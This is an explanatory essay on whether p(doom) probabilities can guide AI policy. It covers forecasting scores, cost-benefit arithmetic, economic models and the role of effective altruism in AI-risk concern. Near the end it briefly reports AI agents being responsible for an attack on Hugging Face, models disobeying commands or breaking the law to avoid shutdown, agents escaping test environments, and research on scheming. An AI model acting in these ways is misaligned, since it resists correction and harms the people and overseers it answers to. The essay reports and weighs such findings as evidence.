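Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on p(doom) figures. They argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. When they reissued the essay there in October 2026, they added that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Defenders of p(doom) estimates reply that a government can't choose an AI policy without some view of how likely a disaster is.

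### Three ways to back up a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by deducing the answer from a theory, or by asking for trust in their judgement. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set might change its estimate by 20%, which is still good enough to set a price. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no exact precedent, but forecasters could still treat it as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For AI,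 people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters most need to know.

Records of harm from AI don't give a reliable estimate of extinction risk either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend. A trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people fear.

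A theory can sometimes replace past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate roughly how often larger ones should happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an impact is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do about them, and no theory predicts those.

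P(doom) figures therefore rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. These estimates still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

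They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and because a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment in AI safety circles. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who call for restrictions have to prove their case.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

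Narayanan and Kapoor base the burden of proof on the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The ban would restrict companies and researchers who rely on open models, and they could fairly ask why. A minister who answered "because the risk is 10%" would have to explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or individuals using such figures for their own decisions.

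But deciding to leave AI companies alone also rests on the controversial belief that AI is safe enough, which reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader of the essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

The principle is more convincing when read as a demand for reasons. People who want to slow AI down should explain how a disaster could happen and how a slowdown would prevent it, and they can't do that just by giving a percentage.

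### How forecasters earn trust

A forecaster can also earn trust through a good record. One test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days is well calibrated if it rains on seven of them.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. Each outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better:

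(7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × (0 − 0.7)²) ÷ 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Someone who gave a 50% chance of rain every day would score 0.25, while someone who said 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one would score 0.01.

Scoring a forecast means waiting for its deadline, which Harford calls not wholly satisfactory when the event is everyone's death. Nobody will be left to score the forecast if it comes true, and a deadline that passes safely is only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook also includes forecasts of smaller disasters, in an attempt to get round this problem. Tetlock knew about the problem before the 2022 tournament he helped to organise. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

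A good record on ordinary questions is very weak evidence that someone can forecast rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If the disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores for that question differ by only 0.0001. Forecasting 72% instead of 70% for an event that does happen improves a score by more than 100 times that amount.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The two would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. The same is true of one who habitually plays them down, because a wrong forecast raises the Brier score on average by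 the square of its distance from the true probability, whether it is too high or too low.

Another common measure, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters to report the higher end of their range. This incentive should be weaker for extinction forecasts, since nobody would be alive to score them if extinction happened.

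The tournament's results support the warning about records, since forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions didn't predict their views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and neither rule would help predict the first AI catastrophe.

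On the resolved questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Shendruk's claim that combining expert predictions turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number" is therefore too dismissive in general. Combining forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share, and nobody can check whether they share one about extinction.

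### Can anyone do without probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that there's nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. Their critics go further, saying that every decision about AI implies one. A minister who refuses to delay a new system for a year is acting as if the risk is too small to justify the delay. A minister who calls the risk "speculative" is still making that judgement, but in a way that is harder for others to question.

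Words can also hide disagreement. Lina Khan, when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousandth of hers. They tell the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But without the number, other optimists would have assumed she agreed with them.

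Different p(doom) figures might lead to the same policy. One reader of Hanania's article thought that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance called for very similar responses, since either way people should try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. If so, there is little point in arguing about whose p(doom) is right, but that depends on how much people would have to give up to reduce the risk.

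### When is a delay worth it?

Suppose that p is the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives on schedule, and that a delay would remove a fraction f of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves p × f × 8 billion lives in expectation. It also costs lives if AI would have cured diseases sooner. If C is the number of lives lost this way, the delay is worthwhile when p is higher than

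C ÷ (f × 8 billion)

About 170,000 people die every day. Assume, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A day's delay would then cost 17,000 lives and a year's delay 6.2 million. These are three possible policies, with invented effects on the risk:

| Policy | Lives lost to delay | Share of risk removed | Break-even p(doom) | Worthwhile at 0.1%? | At 2%? | At 20%? |
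|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of extra tests | 0.24 million | 5% | 0.06% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-year delay | 6.2 million | 10% | 0.8% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty-year ban | 124 million | 50% | 3.1% | No | No | Yes |

Someone who can pick only one policy should choose the tests if their p(doom) is 0.1%, the one-year delay if it is 2%, and the ban if it is 20%. Hanania's reader is right about cheap policies, because both 2% and 17% justify the tests and the one-year delay, but wrong about expensive ones, because only 17% justifies the ban.

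The answer depends just as much on how much risk the policy removes. If the one-year delay removed only 1% of the risk, its break-even point would rise to 7.8%, and someone with a p(doom) of 2% should oppose it. If a rival company would build the same system on the original date anyway, the delay would achieve nothing, however high the risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need an estimate of what a policy would change, which a p(doom) figure doesn't provide. The commenter also doubted that anyone could define what the risk would be if no one did safety work, because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product.

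These sums count only people alive today. Adding all future generations would push every break-even point close to zero and bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

### Gowers's eight million lives

Gowers used similar arithmetic to explain why Jacob Tsimerman wanted mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would in expectation save one thousandth of more than 8 billion people, or over 8 million lives.

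The calculation doesn't require a p(doom) figure, as long as the risk starts at 0.1% or more. It assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a one in 1,000 chance of saving everybody is worth as much as saving eight million people for certain. The risk also has to fall by 0.1 percentage points, because removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save only about 800,000 lives in expectation.

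The largest assumption is that mathematicians can make a difference of this size, and Gowers wrote only that it would be worth doing "if" they can. Their chance of success wouldn't need to be high. An institute that cost $40 million and had a one in 1,000 chance of achieving the full cut would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each, the same as GiveWell's grants. But nobody knows whether the institute's chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

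### How much should a country spend?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people who caught it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

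In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. His main case makes four assumptions:

- Without any spending, the risk is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
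- Future generations count for nothing.

The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount is 23.2% if the risk starts at 2%, 8.3% if it starts at 0.5%, and zero if it starts at 0.1%.

Optimal spending falls to zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. By Jones's rough test, spending is worthwhile if the product of two numbers exceeds 1. The first is the value of the lives that spending could save, as a share of a year's GDP per head, which is 0.6 in the main case. The second is the effectiveness of the spending, which is 0.5 for each year's worth of GDP over ten years, or 5. The product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. At a tenth of the risk, the product is 0.3, so it isn't. On this approximation, the break-even risk is about a third of 1%.

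If safety work were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would again be zero, even with a 1% risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk between 0% and 2% and also varied the other uncertain values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. For the United States that is about $290 billion, more than 1,800 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety grants in 2025. His assumptions about effectiveness are guesses, and he doesn't show that safety researchers could make good use of so much money. He also assumes that AI development will go ahead, so policymakers can't use his model to decide whether to slow it down.

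### How much risk is worth taking?

Economists have also calculated the highest risk at which developing advanced AI would still be worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assumed advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. They found that even then, society should go ahead only if the one-off chance of extinction was below 0.28%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has a simple model with a limit of 97%. He considers only people alive today and assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, which would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it adds to their expected years of life whenever

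(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The two limits differ so much largely because the models assume different benefits. In Growiec and Prettner's model people become richer, and extra money helps them less the more they have, whereas in Bostrom's they gain centuries of life. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an earlier model by Jones with a similar result: faster growth is worth a risk of extinction only if extra consumption keeps its value unusually well as people get richer, or if AI greatly lengthens their lives.

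Bostrom's limit also depends heavily on his assumptions. If AI added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give 33% instead of 97%. He gets the 97% by comparing launching AI now with never launching it. When he adds the option of waiting for AI to become safer, he finds that people often should wait if the risk is high, though usually for less than ten years.

A gamble that raises average life expectancy can still be a terrible one. If advanced AI had a 96% risk of killing everyone, people could expect another 56 years on average instead of 40, but they would almost certainly all die immediately. Häggström called Bostrom's case for moving fast on AI "abhorrent". He had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

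Somebody with a p(doom) of 10% would stop AI development if they used Growiec and Prettner's figures, but continue it if they used Bostrom's. Even a perfectly accurate p(doom) wouldn't settle which figures to use.

### Alternatives to a single number

A government can check a policy against a range of estimates instead of choosing one. In the example above, the two weeks of tests are worthwhile at every p(doom) from 0.1% upwards, so officials who disagree about the risk can all support them. Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter standard, that a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Extra tests could meet that standard if they also caught ordinary faults. One of their readers proposed also asking whether the policy would still help if the risk were high.

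Scenarios describe how a disaster might happen. Harford tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if their forecast was perfectly accurate, they couldn't have learned from it that customers would want laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government couldn't learn from a correct p(doom) which disaster to prepare for.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining particular routes to catastrophe, including those that would leave survivors. It discusses a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, and any government would want to prevent it. But a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, and ministers dividing a budget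 between several scenarios still need some idea of how likely each one is.

Forecasters can also predict earlier events that people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor support this, but they warn that the easiest events to check may not matter much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by results in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. They would rather measure how AI changes the way people do their jobs. For the risk of losing control of AI, a better measure might be how often AI agents break out of their test environments. A government could announce in advance what it would do if that rate rose.

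Safety thresholds turn such commitments into rules. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes barring companies from running more than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe in a year. The limit would therefore allow more risk in one year than the 10% that Evan Hubinger gave as his minimum estimate for ten years.

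Gan also asks whether a company could obey a limit like this without falling more than a year behind schedule, which might let a rival overtake it. In one example, the final AI system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available for the whole project. If research went at less than 57% of that speed, the company would have to exceed the limit or miss the deadline.

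Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger. The assessors would also have to estimate each month's risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do reliably. A threshold based on something observable, such as a system's ability to hack well-defended computers, would be easier to enforce, though somebody would still have to judge how dangerous that ability was.

### Where critics and defenders agree

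Few defenders claim that p(doom) is a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, not to stop publishing, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing such explanations.

They also agree with many effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* credits the movement with championing pandemic preparation and accepts its use of expected value for that purpose. In 2019, before Covid-19, an international report warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments have ignored most of them, which shows that better evidence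 for a risk doesn't guarantee action.

Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly worried about cyberattacks. They think the possibility of swarms of AI agents taking over the internet at least deserves study. The insurance market Lloyd's already refuses to cover severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can pay.

Stronger defences against diseases and hackers would be worth having at almost any p(doom), because people can cause outbreaks and cyberattacks without AI. The remaining dispute is about slowing AI development itself. That would have much larger downsides, so the case for it depends far more on how large the risk is and how much a slowdown would reduce it.

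## Does concern about AI risk depend on effective altruism?

David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on effective altruist billionaires. Whether effective altruists spread the concern, whether the people who voice it belong to the movement, and whether AI is dangerous are separate questions. Sacks could be right or wrong about the donors regardless of how dangerous AI is.

### When the origin of a belief matters

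Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against bans elsewhere. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains that it doesn't matter who first noticed that smoking is harmful, because the independent evidence is overwhelming. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. But Boudry thinks the origin of a belief is often informative when independent evidence is missing. If a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you have good reason to doubt him, although he could still be right.

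Rationalists have made the same point. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, notes that people who can't check a chess computer's moves trust those moves because they understand how the computer finds them.

Every belief has accidental causes, though, and they can't all be reasons for doubt. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that his contemporaries at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction about language while those at Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova thinks that discovering an accidental cause of your belief should lower your confidence when it is evidence that you have made a mistake. A clear case would be learning that somebody hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. A student who first heard about AI risk from a campus effective altruism group is in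 a position more like Cohen's.

Learning that a group's concern about AI has a biased origin is a reason to give its opinion less weight, but not to think AI is safer than you did before you heard it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, then learn that a group of clever people are convinced it is. If such a group would reach that conclusion 90% of the time when AI is dangerous and 30% of the time when it isn't, their opinion should triple your odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises your estimate to 25%. If the group would reach it 90% of the time either way, because it mostly recruits people who are already worried, its opinion isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10%.

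The same applies to disreputable allies. *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others* discusses "unwelcome epistemic company", the problem of finding that someone unreliable or immoral agrees with you. Sam Bankman-Fried funded work on AI risk. His agreement would count against the concern only if his opinions about AI were wrong more often than right, and his fraud doesn't show that they were.

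### Who worried first

The concern is much older than effective altruism. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer".

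In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good set out an argument that people who fear superintelligence still use. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction.

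Good didn't call for anyone to act on his argument. The people who eventually acted on it met on transhumanist mailing lists. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, founded in 2000, originally aimed to speed up the development of advanced AI and began working on the risks only in 2005. Nick Bostrom talked with its members for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on their ideas. The Oxford group didn't adopt the name "effective altruism" until 2011.

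Effective altruists therefore inherited the concern, but they provided funding it had lacked. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently, and US government funders still have little interest in it. Most safety organisations have relied on donors who fear advanced AI and often have strong ties to effective altruism. Even Stuart Russell, an established computer scientist with his own reasons for concern, built his research centre at Berkeley with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

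But money can't explain why the concern spread so quickly after 2022. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said on the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many sceptics on the edges of the community suddenly became very worried when they saw what ChatGPT could do. If effective altruism had never existed, somebody would probably have revived Good's argument at that point, but with far fewer researchers to call on. So the movement did matter, but it is an exaggeration to say that nobody would take the issue seriously without it.

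### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the technology they now warn about, and both say its progress changed their minds. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now expected it in 20 years or less. He had come to think that digital systems have an important advantage over brains, because identical copies can share what each one learns. Bengio had also thought human-level AI was a long way off, and dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT's release.

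These reasons concern the technology, so other experts can assess them without knowing anything about the two men's friends or donors. They aren't entirely new, since Bostrom listed memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds in 2014. But Hinton and Bengio have a far better understanding of how neural networks learn than Bostrom did, so their agreement is more informative than another philosopher's would be.

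Many of the politicians and campaigners who want to restrain AI have no obvious connection to effective altruism either. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes a Washington conference in September 2026 where Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in calling for restrictions. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow development and cut China off from American AI.

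Some of this concern is about issues other than extinction. Bannon has also talked about job losses, child safety and the tech industry's political power. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. A count of people who want stricter rules would therefore overstate how many agree with Yudkowsky.

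### Why ten estimates may be worth only two

Suppose ten people estimate the height of a tower. If each measures it separately, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the average will probably be closer to the true height than a typical estimate. If nine of them copy the first, all ten estimates rest on a single measurement.

Estimates of p(doom) usually fall somewhere in between. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

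n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Asking another 990 people from the same circle would raise it only to about 2.

Reading one another's estimates increases the correlation between them. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that people give more similar answers when they see each other's predictions, and that the group can perform worse as a result. Safety researchers do something similar when they read the same forum and move their figures towards those of colleagues they respect.

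Because their estimates are correlated, if ten of them put the risk at 20%, an outsider should give this about as much weight as two independent opinions. A shared mistake could make the estimates too high or too low. Sceptics can share mistakes too, as superforecasters did when they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

One partial remedy is to ask people what they would think if they ignored everyone else. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts this way in 2023 and early 2024. The most common story was still an AI takeover, but some of the experts questioned its assumptions or worried more about inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human control. They clearly weren't all repeating one opinion, but nobody can completely set aside the books and conversations that taught them how to think about a subject.

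### Studies of the AI safety community

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their example, a student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career in AI after following the community's debates, and takes a job building language models. The student keeps up with safety research on the same forums, so recruitment and research reinforce each other.

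Ahmed told Overthink that newcomers come mostly from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics and physics, and start by reading a small canon, including books by Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. They publish much of their research on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.

The social ties are also unusually close. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. It also quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts to teach language to apes 50 years ago, when researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper takes scheming seriously but warns that most of the evidence comes from a small, close-knit group who already expected superintelligence soon and may read too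 much into what AI systems do.

Independent checks would help catch such mistakes, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite an independent check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. The sample also included no papers from other branches of AI, so it can't show that alignment researchers check their work less than other AI researchers do.

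Members of the community often accept these criticisms. The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. Others say the normal academic process is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". This delay is a good reason to publish first and review later, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders repeat the most important experiments afterwards.

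Shanil Wijesinghe, an effective altruist who works for a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that people in the movement share values but can interpret them differently. The range of opinions among the 17 experts supports this, though people who disagree about the details can still share a mistaken premise.

Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the community sustains its beliefs, and such a study can't show whether the beliefs are false. Ahmed also isn't neutral, since she told Overthink that universities, companies and governments had fallen "for this hype". A sociologist could study the critics of AI risk in the same way, since they also have their own conferences, reading lists and friends.

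### Do sceptics have something to gain?

Texas Public Radio names several prominent people who oppose strict regulation or play down the danger. Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are venture capitalists, Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang's company sells most of the chips that AI developers use. They might well call AI safe even if it weren't. If so, their reassurance is as uninformative as alarm from a group that recruits only worried people, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

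Their arguments need separate answers. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that AI wouldn't cause mass unemployment because earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed. Economists can check that history without trusting him, and then ask whether AI will follow the same pattern.

Many sceptics don't have an obvious financial interest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are academics, and superforecasters come from many occupations. Money can also encourage people to emphasise the risk. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own company as the one responsible enough to build it. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits had to clear a "much, much lower bar" at OpenAI than claims about its downsides.

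Statements against the speaker's own interests are usually more credible, but it can be hard to tell which statements those are. In September 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in a prospectus, because investors who lose money may sue over one they left out. The warning may therefore be less against Anthropic's interests than it looks.

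### What the public thinks

Public concern about AI extends far beyond effective altruism. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The 1% to 2% who know what effective altruism is could account for at most two of those 63 percentage points.

This is better evidence of who is worried than of why. Someone who has never heard of effective altruism may still have read a warning from a researcher whose salary the movement paid. But Americans had other reasons to distrust AI, such as the threat to their jobs. Even before the Hugging Face attack, the Ipsos survey had found that most of them wanted to slow AI down.

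The polls are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Most people haven't studied AI risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that their answers can change enormously with the format of the question. Someone who tells a pollster that the risk is "moderate" may be expressing unease rather than estimating a probability.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

The Hugging Face attack is evidence that doesn't require trust in either side. Hugging Face reported it first, and OpenAI then admitted that its agents were responsible, although the admission was embarrassing and invited regulation. A reader who distrusts METR can still accept that the attack happened. METR's explanation of what the agents were trying to do requires more trust, because it depends on how the investigators interpreted the records.

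Experiments are most useful when opponents can repeat them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models would sometimes break the law or disobey direct commands to avoid being shut down. A sceptic who suspects the researchers steered the models towards this result can run similar tests, change the instructions and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the original result is weaker evidence of what the models would do in ordinary use.

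People can also examine each premise of an argument, whoever wrote it. Good's intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next. Researchers can look for this by measuring how much faster companies make progress when AI does more of the work, but the companies hold most of the data. For now, outsiders have to trust both the company and the evaluator, as they do with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.
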